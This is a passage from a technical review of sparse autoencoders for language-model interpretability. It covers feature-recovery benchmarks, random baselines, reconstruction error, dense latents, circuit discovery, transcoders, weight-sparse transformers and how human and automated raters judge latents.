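In the earlier example with four latents, the activation was (2, 2, 3) and the crude encoder gave latent 4 a weight of 3.67 and latent 3 a weight of 3. Matching Pursuit also starts with latent 4 at 3.67, but subtracting that latent's contribution leaves (−0.44, −0.44, 1.78), so latent 3 gets a weight of 1.78. The squared error is 0.40, compared with 1.89 for the crude encoder.

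The same ability lets the SAE fit things that are not features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its direction match and F1 fell. They conclude that it exploits the interference between features. Part of the remainder after each subtraction is interference, and the next latent can reduce the error by pointing along it even if no feature does. An activation with fewer dimensions also has fewer numbers to rebuild, so 25 directions chosen one after another will reconstruct more of it whether or not they match features.

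A little of this correction may still help. The blog post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, by one of the benchmark's creators, describes letting Anthropic's model Claude search for better designs on SynthSAEBench. One successful change let the encoder revise its first estimate using the remaining error. With more than three rounds of revision, the explained variance rose but the latents tracked the features less well. Together with several other changes, this revision step raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best direction match from 0.78 to 0.84. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method, which switches off active latents whose removal would hardly worsen the reconstruction. These designs were tuned to a single set of artificial data, and the post reports mixed results on language models so far.

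### Right direction, wrong firing

The F1 of 0.97 means the latents fire almost exactly when they should, but the direction match of 0.84, a cosine, corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees between a latent and its feature. The narrow dictionary causes some of this error. A decoder of 4,096 latents trained on the true feature activations, so that firing was perfect, still reached a direction match of only about 0.87. The likely reason is hedging, since most features have no latent of their own.

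Absorption produces the reverse combination, as when the latent for "starts with S" had the right decoder direction but did not fire on "short". The two measures also moved in opposite directions when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the data so that the strength of each feature varied more: the direction match improved and F1 fell for every design. Strong occurrences of a feature made its direction easier to learn, but weak ones became hard to distinguish from interference.

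Many studies check only the decoder directions against the known features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, criticises this practice for treating a claim about the decoder as if it also settled how the encoder behaves. A high cosine similarity is good evidence about what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but using the latent as a detector requires evidence about when it fires.

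### Three designs that missed most of the features

SAEs failed most strikingly in a simpler test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and activated each feature independently, with an average of 20 present per input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so too few latents or a wrong average L0 could not explain a failure.

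In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost no features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. In the other version, some features were far more common than others, as is probably true of language models. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

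Those three mostly found the most frequent features, so the result is less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most frequent 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43 percent for almost 99 percent. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still represent much of a typical activation correctly. But it would be a poor tool for finding a rare feature, and the explained variance would not reveal this.

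Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between features and their closest latents.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
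| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

All four designs recovered the features better with 100 active latents than with 20, although only 34 features are present on average. The designs that reconstructed better also tended to have better features, so reconstruction was some guide to how the designs ranked, but it was a poor guide to how good their features were. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same variance, yet the sparser TopK SAE recovered the features better, with a score of 0.644 compared with 0.489.

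Matryoshka ranks last in this table but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. The two teams used different recovery scores and probably different dictionary widths. Training settings may also matter, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings and Matryoshka's training loss for their data. So a figure like "7 to 9 percent" describes a design as one team trained it, and the design might do better with other settings.

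### Was the task possible?

The data with 100 dimensions may also have been unreasonably hard. In compressed sensing, a standard estimate holds that picking out k active features from N possible ones, when their directions are random and known, takes about

2k ln(N/k)

dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 200, twice as many as the data had. *Structured Sparsity* (2015) describes methods that need far fewer measurements when the active items come in known groups or trees, but these features were independent.

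TopK's success in the first version doesn't contradict the estimate, which concerns reading the features off a single activation. An SAE learns its directions from many activations, and much of the interference averages out over them. A dictionary can therefore be correct even if most individual codes are wrong. By a rough calculation, an encoder with all 3,200 correct directions that kept the 20 largest dot products would pick about 7 of the 20 features present and 13 that were absent. Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions, so the 99.9 percent isn't evidence that TopK's latents fired at the right times.

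Applying the formula to other cases suggests where real models might stand. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features it has or how many are active at once, so the last three rows are guesses.

| Data | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' test | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 203 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 420 |
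| Gemma 2 2B, few active | 2,304 | 73,728 | 50 | 730 |
| Gemma 2 2B, many active | 2,304 | 73,728 | 200 | 2,364 |
| Gemma 2 2B, many active, more features | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 3,407 |

SynthSAEBench is well within the limit, so the imperfect recovery there isn't because the task is impossible. Gemma's features should be readable in principle if about 50 are active at a time, but if several hundred are, the codes may be ambiguous however good the dictionary is. The number of active features matters much more than the total number, because the total enters the estimate only through a logarithm. The estimate isn't conclusive, since it assumes random directions and exact data, which a language model doesn't have. But it is a reason not to assume that the 7 to 9 percent applies to real models.

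### Baselines with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual scores for SAEs on language models can distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They built three such baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but whenever one falls below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, training pushes it back.
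- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder directions are random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well a single latent detects a labelled concept, such as a topic or a language. Editing measures whether swapping latents changes one fact without disturbing others, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

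| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automated interpretability score, the best baseline reached 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that the baselines match trained SAEs. But the closest scores came from different baselines, the 0.69 in probing from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 in editing from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither was close on both. Across all layers and both main designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, although some of the baselines in that count hardly worked.

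The editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an SAE that changes nothing can score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama had an explained variance of zero, and its probes did no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 in editing. The trained SAE scored only 0.527, so the test could hardly have shown a difference at that layer. In the table above, the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is close to this floor and far from 0.72.

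The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the more serious challenge, but it is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of falling within any latent's permitted range, but a latent can still partly match a feature outside that range. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma typically overlap by only about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a great deal about real features. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

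The encoder is still trained in both decoder baselines. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A latent can therefore learn to fire on a real concept while its decoder adds a random vector. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30 percent of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that the decoder directions match real features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

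SAEs can also score well when the network, rather than the SAE, is randomised. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, but it still receives real text, so the SAE's latents may just respond to particular words.

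The tests also have faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the SAEBench scores for noise and for agreement with known features in synthetic data, and advises against using two of the scores. One of these, Targeted Probe Perturbation, resembles the test in which Leask and colleagues removed a concept's latents, so their finding that larger SAEs tended to do worse now looks less certain.

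### Which failures does the objective cause?

An SAE might miss the features because its encoder is weak, it had too little data, or its training got stuck. More data or better training could fix some of these problems. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) argues that several failures would remain, because the sparse reconstruction objective favours them even with unlimited data.

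The analysis looks at how much of the unexplained activation a candidate direction could capture above the sparsity threshold. Sometimes a direction between several features captures more than any one of them, and the objective merges the features. In other cases it favours splitting one feature across several latents. Absorption arises because latents are chosen in sequence, and each one changes what is left for the next to explain. For the same reason, two training runs that differ in an early choice can produce different dictionaries.

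According to this analysis, sparse reconstruction recovers the true features only under particular conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the inputs on which a latent fires. Otherwise, a latent may match a feature's direction without matching its firing pattern, or the reverse. The encoder, which uses only one multiplication and a threshold, may also be too simple to express the correct rule for when a latent should fire.

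That does not rule out failures of training. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, TopK found nearly all the directions, while BatchTopK found almost none with the same data, width and average L0. The number of features present varied from input to input, which should if anything have favoured BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK showed no such advantage on Gemma, where its frozen baselines also scored close to the trained SAE.

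### Do different samples give the same latents?

In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, SAEs trained from different random starts had mostly different latents. This is evidence against the idea that good reconstruction identifies the real features, because if it did, two SAEs that reconstruct equally well should contain the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the data instead, comparing SAEs trained on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million.

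To compare two dictionaries, they paired up the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner. It counts as shared if, in addition, both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Design | Tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
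| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, yet more than half of their latents were not shared with it. Even when a latent has a counterpart, the two may respond to different things. In one such pair, the first latent fired on medical words and the second on mathematical expressions and code. Pairs with very similar directions agreed much better. In one of these, both latents fired on comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

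The counterpart figures may also partly reflect SAEs starting from the same initial weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Because the samples differ in size, the table also doesn't show how well two SAEs would agree if both were trained on 500 million tokens. The shared fraction was still rising at 50 million, so more data helps. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries would eventually agree if, among other conditions, the objective had only one best dictionary. The ICML analysis gives reason to doubt that this condition holds.

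Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that the latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Several runs might then find the same region of the activation space but divide it up differently, in which case the group of latents would be more reliable to study than any one of them. But runs can also agree and be wrong, because an objective that rewards absorption or hedging can lead every run to the same mistake.

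## Do sparse codes keep what the network actually uses?

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still leave out information the network uses. Squared error weights every direction equally, but later layers depend on some directions far more than others. To check for this, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

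### What loss recovered hides

The baseline for loss recovered is the network's loss with zeros in place of the activation. Suppose the network's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the SAE, and rises to 12.0 with zeros. The score is then

(3.2 − 12.0)/(3.0 − 12.0) = 8.8/9.0 = 97.8 percent.

Even with this nearly perfect score, the loss has risen by 0.2. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as it usually does, the network now gives the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The score is high mainly because the baseline sets a whole layer to zero, which breaks the network, so almost any reconstruction does better. Against a milder baseline with a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would score 90 percent.

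Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed expressing the damage as lost training compute. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and its loss recovered was 98.2 percent. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. These two measures of the same damage differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute.

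Gao and colleagues also measured how widely each latent affects the output. In GPT-2 Small, they removed one active latent at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible tokens changed, at that position and later ones. They then calculated the effective number of scores affected:

(sum of the absolute changes)² / (sum of the squared changes).

This measure is 1 if removing a latent changes only one of four scores, and 4 if it changes all four equally. Dividing it by the total number of scores gives the share of scores affected. That share was 10 to 14 percent for SAE latents and about 60 percent for single numbers in the raw activation.

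Latents had narrower effects on the output when the SAE could use more of them at once (a higher k). The trend reversed only at k = 512, which is close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Detection of 61 labelled concepts also improved and then worsened as k rose. But narrow effects are a good sign only if the network's own features also have narrow effects, as Gao and colleagues hypothesize. A feature that makes the network more or less confident, for example, would change nearly every output score.

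### The error left over

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts this error from the original activation. If an SAE has no latent for some feature, such a map should work well, because the feature's direction is still readable in the activation. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear probe explained 70 to 95 percent of its variance.

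The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew wider, which makes sense if wider dictionaries find more of the missing features. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers at a fixed L0, however wide the dictionary was. It shrank when L0 rose.

A limit on active latents could produce nonlinear error by itself. If an SAE leaves out a feature only when other features are stronger, the omission depends on a comparison, which no linear map can reproduce. The encoder seems to contribute less. When Engels and colleagues used a search algorithm to find better codes with the same decoder and L0, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error was almost unchanged.

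The GPT-4 experiments suggest the same thing. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their SAEs, some error remains however wide the dictionary is, about 20 percent of the variance for k = 32 and 18 percent for k = 128. These figures are extrapolations to unlimited width, but they suggest that widening the dictionary can't fully make up for a low L0.

The leftover error also affects the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The contents of the nonlinear part are less clear. New SAEs trained on each part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54 percent for the linear part. The latents learned from the nonlinear part were also slightly less interpretable. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear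 part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE.

Researchers who trace how latents affect one another across layers usually keep the error as an extra term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

activation = weighted sum of latents + constants + error.

Because the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term exactly equals the original activation, the network's computation is unchanged, and researchers can measure how much of its behaviour depends on the error. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, the error made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance. If they left it out, they would be explaining a damaged version of the network, but keeping it leaves a vector in the explanation that nobody has interpreted.

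### Latents that are nearly always busy

The case for sparse codes assumes that most features are rare. Yet trained SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and sometimes on more than half. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* whether these latents are faults of training or signals that the network carries most of the time.

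Researchers took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents, the ones that are active most often. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. In a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, and the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations. Longer training did not reduce their number.

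Sun and colleagues identified six types of dense latents. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a signal that can be positive or negative.

| Type | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
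| Context-binding | The current subject, which differs from text to text | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Nullspace | How confident the model's prediction is | Removing some of these latents changes the confidence |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing fairly well |
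| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The evidence that the network uses these signals is strongest for the nullspace and context-binding types. Nullspace latents lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts, yet removing one of them changed the model's confidence considerably. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling step that normalises activations, so the signal seems to work largely through that step. Someone who looked only at the tokens the latent promotes would have seen a meaningless list and missed this effect.

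Context-binding latents challenge the idea that each latent should have one fixed meaning. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair and had a language model judge which of the two latents the resulting text resembled. The judge rated 4 percent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 71 percent when given examples from other texts. The latents may mark whichever subject is current, although they could also represent a general property that is hard to name.

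These results weaken the case for extra penalties on frequent firing, which some SAE designers have introduced to get rid of dense latents. An ordinary sparsity penalty already applies every time a latent fires, so a signal present on 40 percent of tokens incurs 400 times the total penalty of an equally strong one present on 0.1 percent. With a further penalty, the SAE may fail to reconstruct the signal or may divide it among many rarer latents, and L0 could fall considerably. The paper's figures imply that the layer-25 SAE has about 105 dense latents, which together account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token. Dropping them would lower L0 by that amount but make the SAE less faithful.

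Some dense latents may still be worth removing. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The retraining test also applies to the subspace as a whole, so the network's own dense signals may lie along directions within it other than those of the latents.

### Training on the output instead

If squared error gives too much weight to parts of the activation that the network hardly uses, one remedy is to train the SAE on the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 Small. They inserted the SAE into the network, kept the network's own weights fixed, and minimised

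KL(output with the SAE, original output) + φ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The second is the usual L1 penalty, with φ setting its strength. Another version also penalised any changes the SAE caused in later layers' activations. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that raised the network's loss by similar amounts.

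| What the SAE learns to match | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| This layer's activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed two and a half times as many active latents as the SAE trained only on the output. In layer 10 the ratio was similar, with an L0 of 163 for the ordinary SAE and 62 for the other. Much of an ordinary code therefore describes parts of the activation that barely affect the network's predictions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data or a wider dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap.

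The SAE with the lowest L0 in the table was also the least faithful in one important respect. It kept the network's output close to the original but changed the activations in later layers much more than the other two SAEs did, so the network was probably reaching similar answers by a different route. SAEs of this kind also learned quite different latents when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed. Training the SAEs to match the later activations as well largely solved both problems, but required about nine more active latents.

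A sparse code can preserve the network's output without correctly explaining how the network produces it. The choice of text also matters, because a feature that is important only in rare situations has little effect on the average loss over ordinary web pages. An end-to-end SAE trained on those pages may not keep it.

### Counting the nodes in a circuit

L0 counts the latents active in one layer, but explaining how a network does something requires connecting latents across layers. Most active latents have little to do with any particular task, so Marks and colleagues looked for the small set, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour. They studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are".

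For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the latent took the value it has on the other sentence. Latents and error terms with a large enough effect became the nodes of the circuit. To test the circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every node fixed at its average. If the preference is 4.0 for the full model, 2.2 for the circuit and 0.4 with every node fixed, the faithfulness is 1.8/3.6, or 0.5. They tested completeness by fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the faithfulness of the rest should be close to 0.

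In the latent circuit, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. Holding only a few nodes of the latent circuit at fixed values eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while doing so with neurons required fixing hundreds.

The comparison with neurons favors the latents because some of the nodes are error terms, and a single error term is an entire vector that can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, the model's performance fell severely. Removing the other error terms lowered it less. The researchers also left the earliest layers out of the test, since latents there often respond to particular words and would not carry over to new sentences.

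A circuit small enough to read can leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences like "the athlete that the managers like does", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, so that they could label each one. The resulting account was understandable: the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries this information past the clause between the subject and the verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21. Absorption can also make such accounts incomplete, because a circuit found with one set of words may not include the latents that take over on other words.

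### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a layer but not the computation that leads to the next one. A transcoder describes part of that computation. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it reads the input to one of the network's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and learns to predict the block's output. It minimises

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + a sparsity penalty,

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. The direct connection between an earlier latent and a later one is then the dot product of the first latent's decoder direction and the second's encoder row. This number is the same for every input, apart from the network's normalisation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks.

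Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in production models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note that this method does not fully explain where attention heads attend, and that the fixed connections are so noisy that researchers still have to trace the circuit separately for each prompt. They also warn that circuits built from learned latents may partly reflect the method as well as the network. A transcoder has the same weakness as an end-to-end SAE, because it can match a block's output without computing it the same way.

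### Sparsity built into the network

Gao and colleagues instead made the network itself sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. Researchers can study the neurons directly, without a learned dictionary.

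They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Holding a circuit at its average value and leaving the rest intact severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

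The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Researchers used another circuit to predict a model's errors on new inputs. The circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good score on the original task, because the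 researchers had not used this failure to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues measured the sixteenfold reduction against circuits of neurons in ordinary models, so it does not show that this approach beats SAEs. The circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents were also much smaller than circuits of neurons. Both teams tested their circuits by fixing supposedly irrelevant nodes at their average values, which is a lenient test. A stricter test gives each of these nodes values it takes on other text, and Gao and colleagues found this much harder to pass in early experiments.

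Their results also give two reasons not to treat sparsity as a single quantity to maximise. First, they made activations sparse as well as weights, allowing only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. Second, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but the nodes in them were generally harder to reduce to on or off. A smaller circuit can therefore leave more to explain about how strongly each node fires.

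The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of leading models. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary models that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

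A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models. The comparison included a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, as well as Pythia-70M. Most weights in the sparse models are zero, and only the nonzero ones need explaining.

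## Do people and automated judges understand sparser codes better?

A circuit of latents explains a behaviour only if someone can work out what the latents stand for. Researchers test this by asking people, or more often language models, to describe and judge latents. The results have been used to support three claims that need separate evidence. There is good evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons, weak evidence that latents are clearer in an SAE with a lower L0, and mixed evidence on whether people do better with short explanations than with long ones.

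### Latents compared with neurons

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate latents from their Pythia-70M SAEs and neurons from the same model. For each unit, raters saw the tokens on which it fired most strongly, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers removed it, and several passages shaded by how strongly it fired. Raters wrote a description of the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

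| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on guessing a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Randomly chosen latents scored 20 points higher than randomly chosen neurons. Among the units that mattered most for a task, the gap was 32 points for verb agreement and more than 45 for professions. These larger gaps are more relevant to explaining a behaviour, because those are the units a person would have to interpret. The profession latents may have scored so well because many respond to gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to spot.

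The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and the paper doesn't report how many there were or give a margin of error. They tended to describe units by topic and overlook grammar, writing something like "text about politics" without considering "plural nouns". A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the rater's description was right.

Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be an accident, but it reflects more than sparsity. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the latents' directions were all learned in training, while a neuron's direction is fixed. The SAEs' L0 ranged from 3 to 215 depending on the part of the model. The paper doesn't break the ratings down by L0, so they show that a learned dictionary is easier to read than neurons, but not how sparse its codes should be.

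### Blinded ratings of different SAEs

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with Gated SAEs, which decide which latents fire and how strongly in two separate steps. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first step, which avoids the shrinking of weights that L1 causes. In many parts of the models, a Gated SAE needed only half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reach the same loss recovered.

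Five people rated 150 latents from SAEs for Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 from SAEs for Gemma 7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if each was interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This difference is equivalent to about one latent in eight moving up a step, for example from "maybe" to "yes". For each model separately, the interval included zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the Gated latents are at least comparable, and don't claim that they are more interpretable.

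In another blinded test, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs used three designs (JumpReLU, Gated and TopK) and three levels of sparsity (an L0 close to 20, 75 or 150). The three designs received similar ratings. The published results do not compare ratings across the levels of L0, which would have been the most direct test of whether people find sparser codes clearer.

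A breakdown by L0 might not have settled much anyway, because it would have left only 135 ratings at each level. If about 60 percent of latents are interpretable, two groups of that size can easily differ by up to 12 percentage points by chance. Human ratings so far could have revealed a large effect of L0 if anyone had looked for it, but probably not a modest one.

### What raters don't get to see

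Most human studies show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this method ignores weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit. The latent for "starts with S", for example, would get a perfect score even though it doesn't activate on "short".

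One proposal is to measure the correlation, over all inputs, between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept in its description. People would have to label every input, which would cost about $600 for a single unit and description with three raters. The raters would also need to be accurate, but in a trial on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, they got 13 percent of the labels wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate correctly marks about 9 of them but also marks about 129 images without one.

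Oikarinen and colleagues cut the method's cost about 150-fold by using a cheap image model to pick the most informative images and by combining several people's labels according to how often raters make mistakes. They applied the method to neurons in vision networks, so their results don't compare levels of sparsity. But their objection also applies to ratings of SAE latents, and it matters more for sparse codes because absorption creates the gaps that such ratings miss.

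### How a language model scores a latent

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most studies now use automated interpretability scores. One language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a description of the latent. A second model uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the latent's real activations. In some versions the second model predicts only whether the latent fires, while in others it predicts how strongly.

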